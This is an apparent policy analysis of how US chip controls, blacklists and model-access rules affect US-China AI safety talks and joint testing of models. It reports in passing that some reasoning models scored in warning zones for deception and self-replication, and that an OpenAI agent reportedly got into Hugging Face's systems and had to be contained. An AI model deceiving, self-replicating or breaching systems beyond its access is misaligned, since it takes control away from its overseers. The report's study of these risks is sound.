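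Two days later Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia after revelations of affairs, one of them with an alleged Chinese spy. The scandal strengthened the case in Washington for tighter chip controls. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that it was extinguishing "already faint hopes" for cooperation on AI safety. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, predicted that the controls would tighten but the dialogue would survive, even though predicting harm to the dialogue would have supported his case against the controls. He regards American export controls as "a policy of the past" that only pushes China towards self-sufficiency.

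BIS released its remote-access rule on 16 November. The same day, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether a new American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains would affect the coming summit. China News Service (2026) reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* that the spokesperson, Mao Ning, criticised closed and exclusive groups in AI but said the two sides were still in contact about the meeting. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

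In September, Xiao had warned against this kind of timing, but the summit went smoothly. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and did not complain about chips.

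This is good evidence that a badly timed chip rule need not spoil a meeting, but a leaders' summit is hard to spoil. Xi was hosting leaders from the whole Asia-Pacific region that week, and the trade truce was due to expire in January. A working meeting of technical officials would be much easier to postpone quietly, and Xiao was mainly concerned about meetings of that kind.

It is unclear whether that meeting took place on time. MacCarthy expected technical discussions before the leaders met. But on 24 November, Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. By early December, neither government seems to have announced a separate session. If it was postponed, the remote-access rule could be the reason, but so could the Nvidia scandal or ordinary delay.

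The main AI result that American officials claimed from Shenzhen was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In an interview on 20 November, Bessent first said this applied to "any military decisions" and then limited it to major operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even the narrower version would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

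Xinhua does not mention a military agreement. It reports a more general remark by Xi, which he had made before, that AI should always remain under human control. So the evidence for the reported commitment is Bessent's description of a private conversation, whereas both governments published the September agreement on the incident channel. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua reported a new body or procedure for AI. At the regional summit, Trump opposed global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

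### Chip sales or alarm over new models

Only the restart of talks in May 2026 clearly fits the scholars' argument. Washington moved to allow H200 sales to China around the turn of the year, and a few months later the two governments agreed to talk about AI again.

There are reasons to doubt that allowing H200 sales led to the talks on AI. Beijing did not treat access to the chip as especially valuable. In November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to its effort to build its own chips, although Nvidia's licensed sales were still worth billions of dollars. The permission was also part of a broader thaw that included a tariff truce and plans for several summits. Trump would probably have gone to Beijing in May even without the H200 permission, and once the leaders were meeting, discussing AI was a small further step.

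At the time, people gave new AI models as the reason for the talks. Bessent, announcing the talks in a CNBC interview, described a sudden jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos and predicted similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. He said the two countries would work on a protocol to keep such models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. The same week, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing cited Mythos as an example of how fast the risks were growing. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called for both countries to "check brakes before setting off", according to Concordia AI.

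The reasons officials gave in public may be incomplete. An American official would not want to say that Washington had traded chips for talks on AI safety, especially while Congress was complaining about the sales. Alarm about new models does not fully explain the talks either, because models had improved quickly throughout the two-year gap without bringing officials together. Most likely, the new models gave both governments a subject they considered urgent, and the thaw gave them an occasion to discuss it. Looser chip rules may have contributed to the thaw, but they were only one part of it.

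The next few months are more informative because the chip rules stopped getting looser. Between May and November, the two governments promised talks, met, and then agreed on an incident channel, while the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy. Washington then tightened the rules on remote access, and three days later Xi still called for more coordination on AI risk.

The official record covers only two rounds of talks and a handful of summits, so a modest effect of the controls could easily be missing from it. The record fits Xiao's description of the controls as one irritant among several better than Tse's view that they are perhaps one of the most significant obstacles. Beijing has broken off talks on other security subjects over Taiwan, and an American president's lack of interest probably did more than any chip rule to keep the AI talks from resuming in 2025. If the controls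 did serious damage, they more likely harmed the content of the talks than reduced their number, since officials can attend every session and still refuse to share test results.

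## How chip and company restrictions affect joint testing of AI models

The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they announced nothing about testing models together. Joint testing would require each country to reveal much more than an incident channel does, so American restrictions could harm it more than other kinds of cooperation. Besides limiting chip exports, Washington blacklists Chinese companies and institutes, refuses visas to some Chinese researchers, and has blocked foreigners from using certain American models. Beijing also restricts its own researchers and companies.

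### What the two countries would share

In a September 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Brian Tse described a plan with three pillars. The first is an agreement among the leading AI powers on red lines for advanced models, which might prohibit systems that could help spread weapons of mass destruction, or that could copy or improve themselves until people no longer understood or controlled them. The second is continuous testing for early warning signs, with shared protocols for governments and companies to exchange the most relevant results. The third is a set of emergency protocols for when a model crosses a threshold, which might call for tighter security or mandatory human oversight.

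Turning a red line into a test requires agreement on many details. Suppose both countries accept that no model should enable an untrained person to attack a power grid. Their testers would have to choose tasks that stand in for such an attack and decide how many attempts a model gets, which software tools it can use, and whether to remove its safeguards first. A model with ten attempts and a code editor will look more dangerous than the same model with one attempt and no tools, so testers who haven't settled these details can report different results even if they use the same tasks.

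Xiao proposed in September 2026 that a joint technical working group meet regularly to exchange experience as models improve. She saw room for agreement on test methods, what developers should test before a release, and how to classify risks and report incidents. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, describes a similar proposal from the World Internet Conference, an organisation close to China's internet regulator. The proposal calls for shared testing tools and platforms that would give early warning across borders. Its emergency protocols, which could suspend risky experiments and halt a model's release, would go further than the measures Tse mentioned.

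Cai Cuihong's main condition for such work is reciprocity. As Concordia AI summarises it, the two countries would exchange incident reports, test methods, and techniques for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses), detecting deepfakes and tracing the origin of content. China would not accept a passive role in a risk assessment or technology review system designed by the United States alone.

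### What Chinese institutes already test

Chinese institutes already have much of what joint testing would need. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. It sets red lines for intolerable outcomes and yellow lines that give early warning of them. A developer can release a model in the green zone with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, it should strengthen safeguards and control how people use the model. In the red zone, it should suspend development or deployment.

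Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies this scheme to seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. According to the notes to Tse's interview, the lab tested more than 20 models, but its own list has 18, of which nine are American, eight Chinese and one French.

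No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were also in the yellow zone for self-replication or deception. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and said they would need to study the threats in more detail.

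Those models are now well out of date. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a February update, added 17 difficult scenarios for testing autonomous cyberattacks and a method in which AI systems find and patch weaknesses. The original tests remain relevant because the lab used Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese and British testers therefore shared part of a method without any agreement between their governments.

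Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing, runs a separate monitoring platform. Its first report, from late 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Testers scored each model separately on capability and safety, and tracked changes over time with a risk index. In *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia reports that over the previous year the highest index rose by 31 per cent for cyber offence, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. On one biology test, only 40 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent of the harmful requests. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk in all four areas, which shows that Concordia was willing to publish results that reflected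 well on American companies.

In May 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. It launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July. In August it announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold, according to AI Safety in China.

Other Chinese institutes have their own tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one set, produced by Zeng Yi's Beijing institute. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Some of CAICT's work would be awkward for a Western partner. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey of possible Chinese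 partners for Western safety institutes, notes that CAICT's testing platform checks for "anti-human inclinations" and for threats to "public order and morality". An agreement on joint testing would have to separate tests for catastrophic risk from tests for politically unwelcome answers.

Chinese developers do less than these institutes. Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University and is now called Z.ai, was among the companies that made safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled those commitments a year later, although compliance elsewhere was also patchy. China Media Project argues that outsiders should judge Chinese safety work by the unresolved failures in Chinese models, not by the number of rules and discussions. A shortage of good test results from Chinese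 companies could therefore have causes unrelated to the United States.

### Where the obstacles come from

| Obstacle to joint testing | Source | Documented effect | Would looser chip rules remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little computing power for tests | US chip rules | Complaints from Chinese laboratories, but no known cancelled test | Partly |
| Blacklisted partners | US Entity List | Licence needed for unpublished material; no known cancelled test | No |
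| No access to some American models | US controls on models | Foreigners lost access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 | No |
| Secrecy and travel limits on Chinese researchers | Beijing | Reported advice against US travel | Not directly |
| Fear of visa trouble or a damaged reputation | Mainly US visa policy and political suspicion in both countries | General complaints, but no known cancelled test | Not directly |
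| Absence from the network of safety institutes | Its members' choices and China's late start | China has no part in the network's joint tests | No |
| Fear of monitoring built into chips | US proposals for enforcing chip rules | Beijing summoned Nvidia in July 2025 | Partly |

Chinese laboratories make the most direct complaint about chips. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, where several Chinese participants said that a laboratory short of computing power has less of it for testing and is more likely to cut corners. They argued that if Washington really cared about safety, it would give them more computing power. This argument would hold even if nobody in China resented the controls, because it doesn't depend on trust.

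Chip restrictions are probably a minor problem for testing institutes, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. A team could therefore test even a very large model on one or two servers, though it would need more to run thousands of long tests quickly. Developers face a harder choice because they must divide their chips among testing, training and serving customers. But Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, so they might well use any extra chips to train bigger models.

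### Blacklisted partners

BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March, saying in its notices that both had supported China's military modernisation. Both were also active in safety exchange. Zhipu had made safety commitments in Seoul, and the academy had co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Beijing where scientists proposed red lines. Five months before the academy was listed, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* named it among the five most promising Chinese partners for foreign safety institutes. The academy also belongs to CnAISDA, the network that represents China abroad on AI safety.

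A listing still allows Americans to meet these organisations, sign statements with them and read their papers. The licence requirement does not cover published material, and the Biden administration made exemptions for work on technical standards (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). An American tester could discuss a public benchmark with the academy but would probably need a licence to share unpublished test tasks. Testers have good reason to keep their best tasks unpublished, because developers could train models to pass published ones. The listings therefore restrict some of the material that joint testing would need most.

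There does not seem to be a documented case of a listing stopping a joint test, and published exchange with Zhipu has continued. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reports that Zhipu disclosed more to an American-based nonprofit about how it assesses risk, although reviewers still found such disclosures inadequate across the industry.

In November 2026 Zhipu and Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which covers models whose parameters anyone can download. It uses red and yellow lines from version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in it that developers need a wider safety margin before an open release, since they can't withdraw the model or watch how people use it. They thank participants in a Shanghai workshop that Concordia held with FAR.AI, an American safety research group.

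Xiao also cites a case in which an open model from Z.ai, a blacklisted Chinese company, reportedly helped to contain an OpenAI agent that had got into Hugging Face's systems. The model was useful in this American emergency only because it was already public. Blacklisting would matter most for tests that involve secret tasks or an American government institute, and none of these cases involved either.

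Being on the Entity List can also discourage a company from being candid. BIS, which runs the list, is part of the Commerce Department, and so is the American government's testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A Chinese company that told CAISI its new model was very good at hacking would be telling the department that runs the list, and even a promise of confidentiality might not reassure the company's lawyers.

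In Shanghai, Graylin heard more requests for removal from American lists than for anything else, including access to advanced chip manufacturing. Chinese participants said removal would require little of Washington and be highly symbolic for Beijing. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against their designations, while Huawei had accepted that its designation was permanent. The requests came partly from companies with money at stake, and they are weak evidence of whether those companies would share test results once they were removed.

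More Chinese firms may be added to the Entity List. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 others, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, Stan (2026) reported in June in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. By late July, some new listings seemed certain to Uren (2026), writing in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies it says work with the Chinese military, and added Alibaba in June (Frontado 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). That list mainly affects business with the Pentagon and does not by itself require export licences, so it should not count as the same kind of obstacle.

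### Access to models and test results

Cai's demand for reciprocity is difficult to meet because the two countries release their models differently. Chinese companies publish many of their best models as open weights, so foreign testers can download and study them without asking anyone in China. According to the newsletter AI Under Heaven, Britain's AI Security Institute tested DeepSeek's safeguards and found that a user could get around the cybersecurity safeguards just by asking again.

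Testers in China can usually only query the strongest American models over the internet, on terms the developer sets. They can't inspect a model's parameters or remove its safeguards to see what it can do without them. The US government can also cut off this access. In June 2026, it briefly restricted two Anthropic models, which blocked foreigners from using them, according to RANE's *China Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). That restriction, which was unrelated to chips, is the clearest documented case of an American rule preventing Chinese testers from accessing models.

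Beijing was considering similar measures. RANE writes that Chinese officials met AI companies to discuss limiting exports of advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, and making it an offence under the National Security Law to leak proprietary AI technology. If this became law, a Chinese tester might have to ask a lawyer whether a detailed test result counted as a leak. By late October China had new export controls on AI. AI Safety in China described them as "not the end of open weight", but they may make it harder to share unpublished models or methods.

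### Travel, reputation and missing counterparts

Xiao is concerned about researchers' future travel and also about their employers, which could face political or regulatory trouble over a frank technical discussion. She suggests meeting online or in third countries. She does not name anyone who withdrew from a test for these reasons, though people who stay away out of caution rarely say so.

Both governments have given researchers grounds for such worries. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions it links to the Chinese military. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Neither measure is a chip rule, and although the chip dispute may have made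 officials in both countries more suspicious, a government worried about spying would have reason to restrict travel without it.

Contact is still possible for some people. Concordia AI's staff visited OpenAI in October 2026, and one of them, Kwan Yee Ng, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But Concordia is unusually well connected abroad, and a Chinese university laboratory may not have the same access.

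China is also absent from the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members have tested models together. The network was formed in 2024, when China had no such institute. CnAISDA followed in 2025, but it does not test frontier models, so it would not fit in easily even if the members invited it. No public evidence shows that chip controls kept China out. Singapore might help make up for China's absence, since its institute belongs to the network and many Chinese and American companies have offices there. Tse considers it a good meeting place for this reason.

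Even willing governments would have trouble deciding who should do the testing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices involved in frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation. The June 2026 executive order started a classified process for testing cyber abilities, but participation is voluntary. Responsibility in China is also divided among several ministries and security agencies. Even if Washington lifted every chip control, a Chinese testing team would not know which American office could promise to keep its results confidential.

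### The H20 and chips that report their location

Chip controls more directly affect the hardware that a future agreement might use for verification. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington said it would license the H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. In the September interview, Tse said that Chinese regulators were particularly worried about remote location tracking and remote shutdown.

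A trusted server can check a chip's location without satellites. It sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. The server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow this down. The method can show that a chip is not in the country where its owner claims to keep it, and it doesn't require anyone to be able to switch the chip off. But a Chinese buyer who already distrusts the manufacturer cannot easily confirm that the location feature does nothing else.

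The same components could help verify an agreement between the two countries. A chip that can sign a statement about itself could confirm that it is in a declared data centre. With more development, it might also confirm that it has not been used in a training run above an agreed size. Without verification, an agreement would require more trust. If the technology is first used to enforce American sanctions, Chinese officials will have reason to be suspicious when Americans later propose it for arms control. And if Chinese companies turn to Huawei, checks built into Nvidia's chips will cover a shrinking share of China's computing power.

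The dispute over location checks provides the strongest argument that chip controls damage joint safety work, because American lawmakers proposed the checks to enforce the controls. But any damage would be to a future agreement, since the two countries have no verification scheme to disrupt.

The H20 affair is also weaker evidence of fear than it seems. Nobody has publicly shown that the chip contained a back door, and Beijing had commercial reasons to discourage purchases. Tse himself said that Chinese industry did not want to depend on American technology and saw this as a critical time to develop its own. Chinese companies were also avoiding another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, which they considered poor quality and somewhat overpriced.

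Enforcement could even help a later agreement by funding the engineering it would need. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. Engineers from both countries could examine a version made for a treaty, which could omit any means of remote shutdown. A legal requirement like the one in the Chip Security Act would make this cooperation harder, because Chinese officials would see the location checks mainly as an American enforcement tool.

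### Whether shared tests would help a rival

Washington might refuse to share test methods even if it trusted China to keep its promises. In January 2025 RAND warned that safety techniques can also make AI systems more capable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The technique can teach a model to support freedom and equality, but it works just as well for Communist Party ideology. Tests can also make models more capable, since a set of hacking tasks that measures whether a model is dangerous can be used to train it to hack better.

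RAND's third example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its discoveries have occasionally led to more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers with few chips. American officials who want the chip controls to work therefore have an extra reason to block exchanges with Chinese researchers. So the controls may make Washington more secretive, an effect the Chinese scholars rarely mention, as well as making Beijing more distrustful.

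Making a technology safer can encourage people to take more risks with it. RAND notes that American officials decided not to share their coded locks for nuclear weapons with Pakistan, partly because they feared the locks would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, China might put an AI model into military systems sooner if the model were easier to control.

RAND partly accepts the objection that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, but argues that even a few months' lead could be valuable if AI progress speeds up. The objection is stronger for tests than for training methods, because Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia already measure hacking and biological abilities, often with public benchmarks. An American institute would therefore reveal little by discussing how to run such tests, though it could reveal much more by sharing tasks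 based on undisclosed software flaws or classified knowledge of weapons.

Research on which topics are safer for cooperation mostly reaches similar conclusions. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, favours verification and shared protocols, while RAND prefers procedures to technical work. RAND adds that the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

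To find where the two countries already agree, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 44 government and company documents. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. In a policy version of this work, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) recommend that the governments discuss how to evaluate dangerous capabilities. They also suggest that governments and companies explore common standards for reliability and for testing models under attack. But agreement on a topic in these documents does not make it safe to share information about it. The team also collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI.

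Graylin heard an idea in Shanghai under which each country would keep most of the dangerous material at home. The two countries would retain their own rules but adopt a common vocabulary for incidents, a common reporting form and a test suite that both recognise. The idea is modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies used to avoid collisions while remaining adversaries. Several Chinese participants also supported, without prompting, an international safety-testing standard like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Graylin cautions that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to gain much support in China, and that cyber, biological and chemical misuse is a better place to start.

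Under such an arrangement, testers could report how many attempts they allowed, which threshold they used and whether the model crossed it, without sending the tasks or the model's answers. Neither country would learn much that it could use to build a more dangerous model. But a company could hide a bad result. American testers could check a Chinese report by downloading the model, if its developer had published the weights. Chinese testers could check an American report only if the American company, and possibly the Commerce Department, let them use the model.

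## Would Beijing cooperate more if the controls were eased?

Easing the chip controls would make AI safer only if the Chinese government then worked more with the US on catastrophic AI risk. The scholars who criticize the controls do not run that government, but some can influence it. The reliability of their predictions depends partly on how well they know what its leaders would do.

### How close the scholars are to power

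Singer and colleagues single out four people who helped build CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi. All four have official ties. Xi Jinping sent Yao a public letter praising his scientific work. Zeng sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. Xue chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to always keep AI under human control.

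Xi used almost the same phrase in Shanghai in July 2026. Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese agencies involved, that the science ministry's early principles have continued to influence the wording of major Chinese documents. But people all over the world have called for human control of AI, so Xi did not necessarily get the phrase from Xue's committee.

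The founding of CnAISDA is better evidence of the scholars' influence. In 2024 the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts told China that it would need an institute of its own even to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts who cared about safety then pressed the government to create one, and several agencies competed to control it. The scholars persuaded the government to act while the chip controls were fully in force, and the incentive seems to have been a seat at an international meeting.

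The result was modest. Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. Sheehan has heard that CnAISDA comes under the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency that coordinates AI policy, but is unsure whether CnAISDA has any power beyond that of its members. This is a common problem in Chinese AI policy. The people best placed to talk to Americans often lack real power, and those who have it often have little experience of foreigners or interest in dealing with them.

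Influence over safety policy is also different from influence over the response to chip controls. Of the four, only Fu has publicly made a similar complaint about the controls. Tse and Xiao, who make it more directly, are not among the four, although Xiao is Fu's deputy. Even if China's leaders listen to Yao and Xue about loss of control, that would be little evidence that Tse or Xiao can predict how the leaders would react if the controls were eased.

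### Sincere insiders or a useful voice

On a favourable reading, these scholars are insiders with real access who are trying to reduce a danger they believe in. Singer and colleagues think the group appears genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk. They date such concern among Chinese technical experts to at least the late 2010s, several years before the first broad chip controls, so the experts did not invent it to attack the controls. They also suggest the group may be influencing the leadership. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor risks, warn of them and respond to emergencies.

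A more sceptical reader would point out that CnAISDA is useful to Beijing. Singer and colleagues themselves think the government backs it mainly to take part in global discussions. The association's website seemed to exist only in English, and its name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. In the op-ed that introduced CnAISDA to foreign readers, Fu also defended open-source AI against the warnings of the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a position that suits Chinese companies.

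Both readings can be true, because a government does not need to tell scholars what to say if it can give a platform to those whose honest opinions suit it. A Chinese scholar who thought the American controls made the world safer would find it hard to say so in public, so the lack of such statements is not evidence that the controls do harm.

All this is reason to give the scholars' testimony less weight, but a convenient argument can still be sound. Such arguments are common in the American debate too. Anthropic wants strict controls on the chips its Chinese competitors use. Nvidia earned billions in China, and its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Either company could be right, but checking its claims requires independent evidence.

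Part of the scholars' case passes that check. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues found that export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main Chinese grievance. So the resentment is real and widespread, at least among the people who talk to American visitors. The scholars also predict that Beijing would share more if the resentment eased, but nobody has yet observed this.

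The scholars' closeness to the official position makes them a better guide to how the government sees the controls. But the government also decides how much to cooperate, so it could make the scholars' prediction come true by withholding cooperation until Washington eased the controls.

### Limits that have little to do with chips

The Cyberspace Administration of China writes most of the country's binding AI rules. Companies must register their models with it and test them before release. According to Sheehan, it built this system mainly to keep AI from disrupting the state's control of online content. In July 2026, people close to the regulators still described safety to Graylin as security and control of information. They paid little attention to chemical or biological misuse, which helps explain Graylin's doubts about proposals on loss of control. A model can pass a test for politically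 sensitive answers and still help someone make a pathogen. These priorities come from domestic politics, and easing the controls on Nvidia chips would not change them.

They are changing for other reasons. Sheehan writes that over about two years the regulator and the bodies under it have begun to cover AI-enabled cyberattacks, risks from AI agents and extreme risks such as loss of control. Paul Triolo, who attended the same Shanghai conference as Graylin, came away more hopeful. He calls Xi's remarks on safety there "groundbreaking" and quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me". The two accounts differ partly because Graylin describes what regulators and laboratories do now, while Triolo describes Xi's remarks, which will take time to become tests that companies have to run, and what specialists have started to build.

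Chinese specialists may also be unable to deliver what Beijing promises. Shanghai AI Lab is probably the country's most capable tester of frontier models, but it also develops them. Triolo found little public evidence that the lab can demand access to unreleased models from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek. Before Beijing could exchange test results on unreleased models, it would have to give some institution the authority to obtain those results.

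Washington has a similar problem. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the new head of CAISI, the American government's testing centre, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, according to Asia Society. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented a new executive order. Asia Society also blames weak institutions for the end of the 2024 Geneva talks. Generalist diplomats and security officials ran those talks without technical capacity or authority over frontier models. It concludes that when institutions are this weak, backing from the two presidents can produce "a channel, not a process".

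Xiao admitted in September 2026 that Beijing had published no agenda for the dialogue, which is also a problem for the scholars' argument. Publishing one would have been easy and required nothing from Washington. If the chip controls were the main obstacle, Beijing could have published a detailed offer conditional on an easing. It may have been keeping its plans private, as governments often do before a negotiation, and an account linked to the state broadcaster did describe possible topics after the September summit.

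Beijing has meanwhile put a lot of diplomatic effort into the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July 2026. Graylin and colleagues report that it is mainly meant to help developing countries build AI infrastructure and skills, and that no major Western democracy joined. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years. China's reasons for wanting to lead such a group would remain even if Washington sold it more chips.

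An example with invented numbers shows how these obstacles combine. Suppose that exchanging unpublished test results requires political willingness in Beijing, institutions with the authority to do it, and an agreed agenda. If the chances of these are 40, 50 and 50 per cent, and they are independent of each other, the exchange has a 10 per cent chance of happening. If easing the chip controls raised the chance of political willingness to 80 per cent, the chance of an exchange would double to 20 per cent, but it would still probably not happen. Giving the right institutions clear authority, which would raise the second figure to 100 per cent, would help just as much without easing the controls.

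### China's own export limits

On 16 October 2026, three weeks after the two governments agreed on an incident channel, Beijing published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would ban or restrict. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for national defence or critical infrastructure. Beijing could also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size.

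Such limits could make joint testing harder. If Beijing treated publishing a model's weights as an export, foreign testers might lose access to the largest Chinese models.

The commerce ministry said one aim was "ensuring that AI remains under human control". Chinese officials were presenting export controls as an AI safety measure, much as the Americans whom Zilan Qian criticises do. They also had other motives, since the list includes 12 solar power technologies unrelated to human control of AI. Beijing evidently thought it could restrict technology and still discuss AI risk with the country most affected, which makes it harder to argue that export controls are incompatible with such talks.

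The scholars could reply that Beijing learned this from Washington. An analyst quoted by PBS News sees the list as a response to Western demands for control over key technologies, and in June the United States had temporarily barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. If the Chinese limits are partly retaliation, easing the US chip controls might persuade Beijing to soften the final version. But the chip controls are only one of several measures Beijing could be responding to.

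### What official calls for cooperation are worth

The best evidence that Beijing would do more is what its leaders have said. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to stop it at critical moments. At Davos in January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries" and offered to help write robust rules. Xi was more concrete in a July 2026 speech, calling for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. All three statements are in MIRI's memo. After the September summit, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

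MIRI chose its examples to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are not a fair sample of what Chinese officials say about AI. Many of the examples call for rules under the United Nations, which is very different from letting American specialists see a Chinese company's test results. Xi's remarks deserve more weight than the others because Chinese officials treat his speeches as guidance.

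The timing of Chinese statements and safety measures gives little support to the idea that they depend on American chip policy.

| Date | American step | Chinese step on AI safety at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Tighter: BIS extends the controls to Nvidia's slower chips | Foreign ministry backs talks on an international body to govern AI |
| December 2024 | Tighter: BIS adds 140 organisations to the Entity List | Industry alliance publishes safety commitments by 17 companies, including DeepSeek |
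| January 2025 | Tighter: AI Diffusion Rule | Ding offers to work on international rules |
| April 2025 | Tighter: Washington stops H20 sales | Politburo session calls for risk warning and emergency response |
| July 2025 | Looser: Washington says it will license the H20 | Companies renew their commitments, but DeepSeek is absent |
| January 2026 | Looser: Washington considers H200 licences case by case | Agreement on official talks in May, and on an incident channel in September |

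Most of these Chinese steps must have taken months to prepare, so they were probably not reactions to the American steps beside them. China seems to have made safety policy largely on its own timetable. Sheehan expects this to continue. He argues that the most important measures for now will be domestic, and that neither country is likely to adopt a measure because the other has promised to do the same.

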